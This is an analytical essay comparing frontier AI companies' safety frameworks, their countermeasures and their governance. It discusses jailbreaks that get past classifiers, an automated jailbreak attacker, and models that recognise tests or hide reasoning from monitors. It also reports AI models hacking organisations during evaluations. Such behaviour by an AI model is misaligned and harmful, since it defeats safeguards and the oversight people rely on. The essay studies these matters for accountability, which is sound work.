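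Meta also made the thresholds easier to reach. The old primary standard required a model to "uniquely enable" a path to catastrophe, meaning it had to be an essential, controlling factor. Now a model generally only has to "substantially contribute", which Meta defines as being a material factor. Meta added loss of control to its list of risks and widened its definition of a frontier model to include any model that equals one Meta has already found dangerous. More models will therefore fall under the framework, but the response to them is less drastic.

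Meta's definition of critical risk is circular. A planned release makes a model critical if the model would uniquely enable an attack "and that risk cannot be mitigated in the proposed deployment context". If Meta believes that a filter would make such a model safe, the model isn't critical on this ground. If Meta has no such filter, the model is critical, and the company may release it only after finding a countermeasure that works. The classification therefore depends on how much Meta trusts its safeguards, although Meta says elsewhere that its thresholds measure risk before any mitigation.

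A model can also be critical because continued development could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance if someone stole the model. Meta gives two versions of the condition for continuing to develop such a model. Its summary of thresholds allows development to proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". The explanation that follows requires safeguards that Meta has shown to reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The explanation is much stricter, because Meta defines a moderate model as one that could not substantially contribute to any of its threat scenarios. Meta does not define "acceptable".

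Meta's security commitment is worded more weakly for critical-risk models than for high-risk ones, although the critical-risk models are more dangerous. For a high-risk model, Meta commits to start protecting the weights more strongly against theft and tampering. For a critical-risk model, it adds the qualifier "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta may have meant only that the strongest security is not always achievable, but under this wording it could cite cost as an excuse for failing to secure the models whose theft would do the most damage.

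Meta is unusually specific about some of its tests. It provisionally treats a model as high risk if the model solves at least 75% of simple hacking exercises in any category, given ten attempts at each, and will not deploy it in that setting until harder tests are complete. If the model then breaks through a simulated corporate network from start to finish without setting off standard alarms, that is enough for a high rating. An outsider with the test results could check whether Meta had followed this rule.

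### Anthropic separates its own plans from its advice to the industry

Anthropic sets out its thresholds in a three-column table. The left column describes a dangerous ability or use. The middle column lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies. The right column recommends what every frontier developer should be able to show when a model reaches that threshold. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to these recommendations unilaterally, for competitive reasons.

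Anthropic's recommendations for developers and its own commitments are similar for known chemical and biological weapons. The threshold is reached when a model can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or use such weapons. Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model makes individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself commits to maintaining or improving its existing filters, access controls and security. It expects to meet the recommendation continuously but offers no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting.

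The gap between the recommendation and Anthropic's own plans is wider for new kinds of weapon. The threshold is reached when a model can replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. Meeting the recommendation would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which is strong enough to resist very capable attackers. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to more types of use, and to give policymakers recommendations on detecting such threats. It does not say that it expects to meet the recommendation, although it does say so for known weapons. The omission might be accidental, but a careful reader would not count on that level of security.

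A separate row of Anthropic's table covers misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The row applies when a company relies heavily on AI systems and gives them enough access to commit sabotage with lasting consequences. Anthropic recommends a strong argument that the systems will not commit such sabotage. For its own models, it plans to describe their abilities, their tendencies and how they are monitored in its Risk Reports, and it again expects to meet the recommendation.

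The most demanding row concerns models that could do the work of Anthropic's entire research staff at up to five times the cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress. A developer should then be able to argue that even its own chief executive could not misuse the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, log all critical development work and use AI to analyse the logs, and have an internal team that finds more ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. These are substantial tasks, but promising to complete security research does not commit Anthropic to reaching any level of security. Anthropic adds that it cannot guarantee how safe AI this advanced will be.

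Even the phrase "we will" in the middle column is less binding than it looks. According to a footnote, the column only summarises commitments made elsewhere, including in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". The company may change these goals, although it will try not to lower one simply because it failed to reach it.

Anthropic's firmest commitments concern disclosure. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and certain internal ones. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Each Risk Report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and Anthropic commits to acknowledging a significant risk even when other companies'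 models add just as much risk.

Under this design, Anthropic must make a public argument when a model crosses a threshold. Outsiders learn more about the company's reasoning from this than they would from a list of safeguards. But no rule specifies what Anthropic must do if the argument is weak. The company promises to delay development only in particular competitive situations. Otherwise, it "would strongly consider" a pause.

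### How single words change the duty

A company that writes "we will pause training" has committed to pausing. If it instead writes "we may consider pausing", it has, strictly speaking, no duty even to consider it, because "may" only gives permission. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses "may" in this way about putting development on hold.

The phrase "as appropriate" qualifies OpenAI's commitments in the *Frontier Governance Framework* to tailor its countermeasures and to update its model reports. The duty remains, but the company judges when it applies. To show a breach, critics would have to prove both that OpenAI had failed to act and that acting had been appropriate. OpenAI keeps even more freedom over consulting outside experts, since it "may solicit" their input.

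When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic undertakes either to keep its practice in line with the description or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". If a report describes a filter and the company later switches it off, the company still keeps its promise by reporting the change, usually in the next Risk Report, which could be months away. The framework also calls for "a strong attempt" to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk. This gives critics a standard to cite, but Anthropic could meet it and still fail to prevent the increase.

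METR's 2025 survey listed commitments to halt development if a dangerous ability arrives before its countermeasures as a common element of these policies. Since then, Meta has removed the word "Stop" from its framework, and Anthropic has limited its firm promises of delay to certain competitive situations. OpenAI's requirement to halt at its Critical threshold is now the clearest among the five companies.

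### Scores against a common standard

In a study published in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues tried to measure such differences across the industry. They work with SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. The team scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, giving more weight to the more important ones. Scores ranged from 8% to 34% of the maximum, with a median of 18%.

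A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. That is 20 percentage points more than the highest-scoring company received, and the gain would come from measures that at least one competitor had already put in writing. The remaining 46% is harder to gain, because it requires practices that no framework contained in full.

The current texts still show why every company scored so low on risk tolerance. OpenAI states how much harm counts as severe, but not what yearly probability of such harm it would accept. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves numerical definitions to its legal documents. The frameworks use words such as "sufficiently" in place of numerical limits.

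The near-zero scores for unknown risks result partly from how companies choose what to track. OpenAI applies its full process only to risks that meet five criteria, one of which is that the company can measure them. Meta requires a plausible path to harm that it can simulate. Nobody can measure or simulate a danger they haven't imagined, so such a danger fails both requirements. The companies also list emerging risks for further study, and OpenAI's list includes a model deliberately performing badly on safety tests, but these lists can only include risks that somebody has already thought of.

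The study's criticism of phrases such as "may consider" is probably its most important result for the duty to act. Such phrases let a company have a detailed framework and still be free not to act when compliance would be expensive.

The study scored only what companies wrote in their frameworks. By August 2026, OpenAI was monitoring the internal reasoning of its strongest models during training and expected staff to pause suspicious activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This earned no marks because it wasn't in the framework that the study scored. A company could also score well with a framework it ignores. The scoring standard is disputable too, because a company that thinks nobody can estimate AI risk numerically loses marks for saying so.

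Some of the scores are also out of date. Anthropic replaced version 2.2, which was in force when the study appeared, with a complete rewrite in February 2026, and Meta issued its second version in April. Meta would probably score higher for adding loss of control and for treating some new risks as critical when it cannot bound their likelihood or severity. It might score lower for dropping "Stop". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 was still in use in September 2026, so the study's criticisms of it still applied.

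### The case for discretion

Companies defend loose wording mainly by arguing that precise wording has failed. The best evidence is in Anthropic's changelog. The company's first policy, from 2023, required stronger safeguards if a model could copy itself and survive without human help. A year later the company decided that this ability, at the level it had described, did not warrant those safeguards, and made it a checkpoint for further testing instead.

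The first policy also called for a full assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model. Anthropic said that repeating the tests left staff less time to improve them, and it extended the interval to six months. It dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer between tested models and the thresholds because the science could not support so exact a figure. It also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance because they could miss new dangers or indicate danger too early.

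These look like real mistakes. Safety teams are small, and a rule that keeps them on low-value work can make a company less safe. The defence also applies to choosing tests, because a hacking exercise that is hard for one generation of models may be trivial for the next.

It is less convincing as a reason for weakening the duties themselves. When experience showed that the three-month interval was too short, Anthropic changed it to six months, which is still a firm rule that outsiders can check. Version 3.0 went much further by replacing lists of required controls for future models, which Anthropic now considers "overly rigid", with arguments that the risk is low.

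The timing of some corrections also invites suspicion. Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its stronger safeguards in May 2025, the same month it first applied those safeguards to a model, Claude Opus 4. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the danger, which came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the filters. That may be right, but Anthropic could have made this argument earlier, and it would have been more convincing if the company had acted on it before having to meet the standard.

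Three-quarters of the changes that Zhu found in existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them. Some changes went the other way. For example, Meta lowered its bar for high risk, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave its oversight trust the power to request outside reviews. If companies were only correcting errors, one would expect a more even split, because some early rules would prove too weak and others too strict. Cautious first drafts might explain part of the imbalance, but it seems too large for them to explain all of it.

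Companies have had to revise their frameworks even where the wording was flexible. Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated research twice since February 2026 and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July it clarified that a steady rate of AI progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have slowed without AI tools. OpenAI had not committed to specific Critical safeguards, so it had no finished standard when Astra arrived.

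The evidence therefore supports letting companies choose their tests much better than it supports letting them choose how to respond to the results. Nobody in 2023 could have picked the right hacking exercise for 2026, but a company could still have promised to hold back a dangerous model until it had shown that its safeguards worked. OpenAI and Meta now make a promise of that kind about release. Anthropic concedes that companies may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument for safety, and would prefer outside bodies to judge which arguments are adequate.

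## What counts as a countermeasure, and when is it enough?

Most frameworks leave the choice of countermeasures to the company. To judge whether a company has done enough, a reader needs to know which danger each countermeasure reduces, which depends mainly on what the countermeasure acts on.

| Acts on | Examples | Danger it reduces | Danger it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Training it to refuse; removing dangerous material from its training data | Casual misuse | Skilled users who get around refusals; anyone who can retrain the model |
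| Its use | Filters, vetted access, account bans | Misuse through the company's own service | Stolen or published weights; misuse by vetted users |
| Its weights | Access controls, limits on outgoing data | Theft | Misuse by ordinary customers; harm the model does inside the company |
| The company's own use | Isolation, limited permissions, logging | Sabotage by staff or by the model; escape from tests | Misuse by customers; actions that nobody recognises as harmful |
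| Its existence | Delay, withdrawal, halting development | Any danger the model would add | Copies that have already left the company |

Refusal training stays in the model wherever it is run, but users can often get around it. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that widely known techniques defeat the refusals of most current models. The company had also removed some dangerous material from its training data, but thought a sophisticated attacker who had the weights could plausibly reverse the effect by training the model further.

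A company's filters and bans only affect use of its own service. TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a surveillance system that kept working after Anthropic banned the account behind it, because the system also ran on models installed on local machines.

RAND defines five levels of security for model weights by the attacks each should stop, from those by amateurs at level one to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at level five. Google DeepMind refers to levels two to four in its framework but, as the Future of Life Institute notes, does not list the controls for each level because it expects them to change.

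Keeping a model off the market does not make it safe inside the company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) covers an unreleased model that Anthropic's staff use heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory models it never meant to release, so the decision not to release it was not a safety measure.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

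AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections that Anthropic first applied to a model in May 2025, and the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes their design. The protections are meant to stop people with roughly an undergraduate science education from using a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although the filters at first covered only biological weapons.

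After consulting biosecurity experts, Anthropic concluded that such people would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months. It therefore did not design the package to withhold every commonly available fact. The package mainly targets universal jailbreaks, which are ways of writing requests that reliably get past a model's safeguards across a whole subject.

Anthropic's published policy history (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 plan for four layers of defence, the first of which is access control. Most people use the model with filters, but vetted organisations can have some filters lifted. By February 2026, one life sciences company could exempt up to 10,000 users, and a few hundred other people had exemptions. People with US security clearances could also use the model without filters on isolated government networks.

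The second layer is a set of real-time classifiers, separate language models that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. To train them, Anthropic described which uses it prohibits, which are clearly harmless, and which are acceptable but close to the prohibited ones, then generated artificial examples of each. The harmless examples teach the classifiers not to block ordinary biology.

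In the third layer, slower and more powerful classifiers review conversations afterwards. They cannot block an answer the user has already received, but they can reveal a jailbreak that the faster classifiers missed. The fourth layer is rapid response. When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it has a language model write many variations of it and retrains the classifiers on them. Anthropic expected to complete simple repairs in one to ten days and deeper ones in weeks or months.

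By February 2026, Anthropic had given the later review a lower priority because the results were not "actionable enough". Repairs were also taking longer than it had hoped. Anthropic therefore relied more on the real-time classifiers than the original design suggests.

These layers are useless if someone steals the weights and runs the model elsewhere, so the package also includes more than 100 security controls. Employees who need access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expires automatically. Staff computers run only approved software. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weight files are very large, a low enough limit would give the company time to notice a theft.

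Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security controls to stop criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and employees who have no access to the model weights. They are not meant to stop states that target the company specifically, or insiders who can obtain access. RAND's third level includes insider threats, so ASL-3 security seems to fall somewhat short of it.

### How a company shows that its protections are enough

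A company first has to say what its protections should achieve. Anthropic's policy required the model to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that the company could not turn this phrase into a well-founded number. It interpreted the phrase as a requirement to find the most likely paths to harm and place significant obstacles on them.

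Anthropic considered stricter readings of its policy, such as a duty to block every path or stop every attack. It rejected them partly because the policy also required monitoring and fast repairs, which would be pointless if no attack could succeed. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic was interpreting its own rule at the moment it needed to comply.

Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks to be available on at most about one day in every five to ten. At that limit, a four-month weapons project would include 12 to 24 days when such a jailbreak was available. Anthropic also expected these jailbreaks to make the model's answers worse. In February 2026, the company reported that it had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak since the launch.

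Red-teaming, in which testers attack a company's defences, provides more direct evidence. Before the launch, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a model protected by an earlier set of classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight. Those four took about 50 hours on average, and at least 33 each. On seven of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers contained less of the relevant detail than answers from a model without safeguards.

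Anthropic acknowledges that these results may overstate the protection in the version it released to customers. Those classifiers were smaller, and the company tuned them to block fewer harmless requests. Participants also tended to move on once an answer passed, so they may not have extracted all the detail they could have.

Red-teaming is more convincing when the testers have advantages that real attackers lack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave US and UK government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores, so they could see how close each attempt had come to succeeding and refine it.

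A residual-risk analysis lists the remaining paths to harm and assesses each one. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report covers paths such as attackers finding a jailbreak themselves, buying one, abusing an exemption, stealing the weights or asking seemingly harmless questions. The company concluded that the remaining risk from known kinds of weapon was very low but not negligible.

It had missed a large path around the blocking classifiers. TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the details from the next Risk Report, published in August. Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 people hired by outside vendors to give feedback on the models held about 133 million exchanges without the classifiers. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the classifiers and the logging.

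An AI search of the conversations flagged 1,197 as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still changed its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low. Its red-teaming could not have exposed the problem, because it tested how well the classifiers worked and this traffic never reached them.

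A safety case combines such evidence into a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind's framework requires one before release and allows for later updates. A good safety case shows which conclusions depend on which assumptions. Anthropic's case for ASL-3, for example, assumes that novices need sustained help and that they can hardly get it without a universal jailbreak, an exemption or stolen weights. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, disputes the first assumption, arguing that some attackers may have only one obstacle left and that a single conversation could remove it. If so, a brief jailbreak that works on one question matters much more than the safety case implies.

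### Automated attacks against the bug bounty

Anthropic pays outside hackers to find weaknesses in its classifiers. As of February 2026, more than 100 were active in a typical month, and a hacker could earn up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Each hacker tries to get informative answers to eight harmful biology questions, and an automated system grades the results.

The same month, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all these hackers together. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records the original wording and the outcome. The company built an automated attacker and compared it with the bounties it ran from 20 April to 11 September 2026, using the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers. For each of the 24 combinations, it compared the attacker's result with the best human submission.

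The automated attacker won 23 of the comparisons and tied the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. The comparison was demanding because it had to match the best human result each time, instead of the average.

The test does not show that the classifiers are good enough. By October Anthropic had published only a short summary, which ranked the attackers but did not include how much dangerous detail either had obtained, so both could have got nothing useful or a great deal. Anthropic also ran the test and judged the result itself. The original goal included chemical weapons, but the comparison covered only biology.

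The bounty hackers also may not have been the strongest human opponents. Thezvi concluded from the August Risk Report that the UK's AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods. Beating the bounty hackers does not show that the automated attacker would beat the institute's specialists.

The result helps Anthropic's testers, who can now look for weaknesses in a new classifier within days. But attackers with comparable models might build a similar system. A program could then do, unattended, work that once took a skilled person 50 hours, and a test based on human effort would overstate the protection.

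### Why a sufficient countermeasure can stop being sufficient

Attackers change their methods in response to each defence. The first ASL-3 classifiers judged requests and answers separately, so attackers could get past them with a request and an answer that each looked harmless alone. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the replacement, a single classifier that reads both together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack on the new system got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. It also acknowledges that no defence is perfectly robust.

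Better tools can weaken a defence even if nobody finds a new jailbreak. ASL-3 relies on the difficulty of getting help over many sessions. A model that can search databases, run scientific software and carry out a long plan may provide more help in one session, so attackers could do more with a jailbreak that works only briefly. Anthropic admits it does not know whether a novice could already get a detailed plan in one session and follow it without further help.

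Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer repair the safeguards on other people's copies. Users can also remove those safeguards by training the model further. According to the ASL-3 standard, it may be "difficult or impossible" for a model to pass the required red-teaming once its weights are public. A company that publishes weights therefore has to be confident that the model will remain safe despite later attacks and tools, whereas a company that runs the model as a service can respond to them.

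### Why loss of control is the hardest risk to counter

Loss of control means that AI systems act against people's intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Countermeasures are least developed for this risk, partly because the model itself may work against them. Anthropic can give hackers eight questions and see whether a filter stops them from getting answers. It has no equally direct test for a model that behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested. A capable model might also learn to hide its intentions from monitors that read its written reasoning.

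Anthropic's August 2026 argument about misaligned models starts from the claim that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. thezvi points out that, by Anthropic's own account, many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Much of the evidence for the claim comes from tests, which a model that was good at acting covertly might recognize as tests. Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

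Those incidents involved containment, one of the most basic countermeasures for a company's own use of a model. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that Anthropic disclosed them a week after OpenAI said its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI company, during an evaluation. Anthropic found its own cases only afterwards, by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Rep. Casar's office (2026) later pressed the company on whether it could affirm that there had been no others. Anthropic paused its external cybersecurity tests and, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026), resumed them with stronger isolation and real-time monitoring.

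Anthropic's planned measures for models that could automate AI research include logs and alignment assessments, which could reveal a model that is sabotaging research. So thezvi goes too far in objecting that the measures do not address loss of control. But neither the logs nor the assessments give the company a proven way to correct such a model or to know that it has found every problem.

Anthropic's progress on its goals has been similarly uneven. It finished the automated attacker almost three months early. In October 2026 it retired its main alignment goal in its existing form, having tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had intended. It had also stopped routinely checking its training data for conflicts with the principles it sets for Claude, because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That result could mean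 that the data was sound or that the check was too weak to find the problems.

### When no known countermeasure is enough

A company may be unable to bring a risk within its tolerance by changing the model, filtering its use, protecting its weights or limiting internal use. If its framework requires the risk to be within tolerance, the company must stop, but what it must stop depends on the source of the danger. If the danger comes only from publishing the weights, the company can keep them private and offer the model as a service. If no filter is good enough for public use, it can still use the model internally. If it cannot prevent theft or control the model, even internal use is too dangerous, and it should delete the model or never train it.

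This case is plausible. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the company had always expected some later countermeasures, such as strong protection against misuse by states, to be "difficult or impossible" to achieve alone. It had hoped that governments would be helping by the time it needed those countermeasures.

Anthropic has already come close to this problem with new kinds of biological weapon. Its controls were not designed to stop attackers as strong as those covered by its recommendation for such weapons. In February 2026 it also doubted that wider filters could make the risk very low without depriving society of too much useful biological research.

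The threshold at that time was a model that could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams make such weapons. In May Anthropic replaced this with the present test, whether a model can substitute for scarce experts, and said that the new test tracked the danger better. According to TNW, Anthropic stated in August that its models might give relevant attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. They would plausibly have met the old one, and Anthropic would then have had to admit that it lacked the security it recommended. The new test may well track the danger better, but the episode shows that a company without an adequate countermeasure can change its rule when it would otherwise have to break it or stop.

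A company should weigh medical research and other benefits of AI when it sets its risk tolerance. The main argument against stopping is that it delays those benefits, but if the company counts them again after finding that a model exceeds the tolerance, the limit no longer restrains it.

A halt need not be permanent, because a countermeasure unknown today may exist in a year. The company should therefore say what evidence would allow it to resume. If it cannot protect the finished weights from theft, it has to decide before training begins whether to halt.

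## Who decides that action is required, and who can check?

When tests leave a lot of room for judgment, a company's duty to act depends on who makes the judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of a junior AI researcher. If it could, the policy then in force required the company to explain how such a model might pursue harmful goals and what it had done to prevent this. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of the threshold, but admitted that reaching that conclusion took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It wrote a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

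### From the test team to the signature

Under Anthropic's current policy, the company's specialists assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Other staff then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans for development and release can go ahead. The policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between them.

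They must then "promptly" share their decision, the report and the staff's comments with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint some of its directors. Previously, the company informed both bodies before it moved forward, according to the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison of the frameworks then in force.

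The board and the trust must explicitly approve a decision to proceed only when marginal risk plays a major role in it, meaning that Anthropic is arguing partly that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. Because this requirement depends on which argument the company chooses, the chief executive and the RSO can proceed without asking either body if they wrongly conclude that the risk is low in absolute terms.

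The board can still dismiss a chief executive, and the trust can use its power over appointments, but these are drastic steps. A board that learns of a decision afterwards has to reverse it, which is harder than withholding consent.

Anthropic makes many decisions between Risk Reports, and the RSO approves the relevant ones based on the company's risk assessments. If Anthropic starts using a risky model internally during that time, the next report must explain how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable.

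The RSO, the employee who applies the policy, also proposes changes to it, interprets unclear passages and receives complaints that the company has broken it. The board must approve any change, after consulting the trust, but interpretations do not need its approval.

### How other companies divide the decision

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees these decisions and "may reverse a decision or mandate a revised course of action". The advisory group placed GPT-5 at the High threshold, so an internal group that doesn't make the final decision can still push a company towards caution.

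The table draws on the Future of Life Institute's comparison for every company except Anthropic. Its details for Google DeepMind and Meta come from earlier versions of their frameworks.

| Company and text | Who advises | Who decides | Who else must approve or can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Specialists who draft the report; staff who comment | Chief executive and RSO | Board and trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role |
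| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | A board committee can reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | Not specified | Internal councils approve the response plan | Nobody outside the councils |
| Meta, July 2025 | Research and product teams; a wider review group if needed | A leadership team, with no members named | Nobody named |
| xAI, August 2025 | Staff who each own a particular risk | Not defined | Nobody named |

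OpenAI gives its board the clearest written power to intervene. Anthropic describes more of the steps before the decision, and none of the other four procedures has a counterpart to its trust. xAI's framework does not specify whom an employee who objected to a release would need to persuade.

### The conflict of interest

The chief executive of an AI company is also responsible for its revenue and release dates. If an assessment finds that a model's safeguards need three more months of work, the company loses sales during that time. If the assessment is too optimistic, much of the harm may fall on people who have no connection with the company. Even an honest executive can accept weak evidence that a model is safe. The RSO has a narrower job but works for the same company, and the policy does not protect the RSO from dismissal.

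Other industries try to separate the two roles. US rules require the largest banks to have a chief risk officer who reports to a committee of the board as well as to the chief executive. The risk officer can then bring bad news to the board without going through the chief executive, who is responsible for profits. Internal auditors, who check whether the risk managers did their work, usually report to the board's audit committee for the same reason.

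In nuclear power and aviation, an operator may not start a reactor, and a manufacturer may not deliver a new type of airliner, until a public authority approves. This requirement gives companies a strong reason to produce convincing evidence of safety. Formal separation between the company and the authority can still fail in practice. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people in total.

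AI companies have copied parts of bank oversight. OpenAI's board committee resembles a bank's risk committee, and OpenAI's framework requires regular outside security audits for models it rates High. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of internal or external audits in the frameworks that Meta and xAI had in November 2025. No company in the table needs a licence to release a model.

### Staff who can object

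Employees often know about a problem before anyone else does. Anthropic gives the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to all staff with regular clearance. Until July 2026, everyone in that larger group was entitled to the full report. Anthropic restricted access because the company was growing and some of the information was highly sensitive. But it also relies on employees who read these versions to object if the public one leaves out something important, and fewer of them can now compare it with the full report.

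Staff can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy to the RSO or to an executive who does not report to the RSO. A complaint about the RSO's conduct must be able to reach a board member. Anthropic must investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms and update the board every quarter on all reports. If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly and "may" tell the public. It also promises to protect people from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

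A description of Anthropic's voluntary commitments lists two other channels, an emergency alert for harmful uses of its services and an open forum for suggestions. In March 2026 the company published revised reporting rules that let staff ask informally whether something might be a breach before making a complaint.

OpenAI's staff can read summaries of the advisory group's findings, and the company has promised to track and investigate every report of a violation. The Future of Life Institute found no internal reporting channel in Google DeepMind's framework or in Meta's. Both companies may have such channels elsewhere, but their frameworks don't link those channels to decisions about dangerous models.

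These channels work best when a company breaks a definite rule. For example, an engineer can report that someone switched off a required log. But an engineer who finds the argument in a Risk Report unconvincing has no breach to report, because the policy leaves it to the chief executive and the RSO to decide whether the argument is adequate. That engineer can only comment on the draft or raise a general concern.

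About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside party to check whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewer can determine whether a report appeared on time and reached the right people, but does not judge whether the report's conclusions were correct. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the result.

Anthropic's own review from October 2024 shows the limits of checking procedure. The company had finished a round of tests three days late and had left basic techniques out of some tests, such as letting the model reason in steps or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the danger minimal in both cases. A procedural reviewer could spot the delay by checking dates, but the missing techniques matter more because a test without them can make a dangerous model look safe.

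### Who may review a Risk Report, and when a review is compulsory

External review is meant to test the conclusions themselves. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous abilities and must know how such tests can mislead. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. Anthropic also rules out teams that depend entirely on business from AI companies, since they would have reason to write what the companies want to read. The trust must approve the choice of reviewers.

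Reviewers receive an almost complete report, from which Anthropic may withhold material only to comply with the law or preserve its legal rights. It may cut much more from the public version, including trade secrets, personal information and anything that could help someone cause harm, and its list of reasons is not exhaustive. It must disclose that each cut exists and aims to give a brief reason. Reviewers comment on whether the cuts are justified and whether they affect any disagreement with the company, without revealing the removed material.

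A full review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated research, and the public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls the first condition "a very high bar". The chief executive, the RSO, the board or the trust can each declare that the second condition holds. The trust can also demand a review of all or part of any report, though the result may stay private.

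Small differences in an estimate can decide whether the first condition holds, because one way to cross the threshold is for automation to double the pace of AI progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. The public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private one gave a central estimate just below two and added that it was "plausible" the true figure was higher. The difference came to light because Anthropic let METR read the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

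The timing limits what a review can do, because reviewers get the report after the two people who decide, the chief executive and the RSO, have approved it. Reviewers get it within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic then asks for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, but even those reviews would come after the approval.

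### What METR could see and publish in 2026

Anthropic has asked for more reviews than its policy requires. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted sabotage report on Opus 4.6, along with the cuts made for the public version. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the automated-research section of the February Risk Report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

Review terms have sometimes been unfavourable to the reviewer. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. They worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for this, but the effect of a veto is hard to judge from published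 reviews, because the public never sees the reviews that a company blocks.

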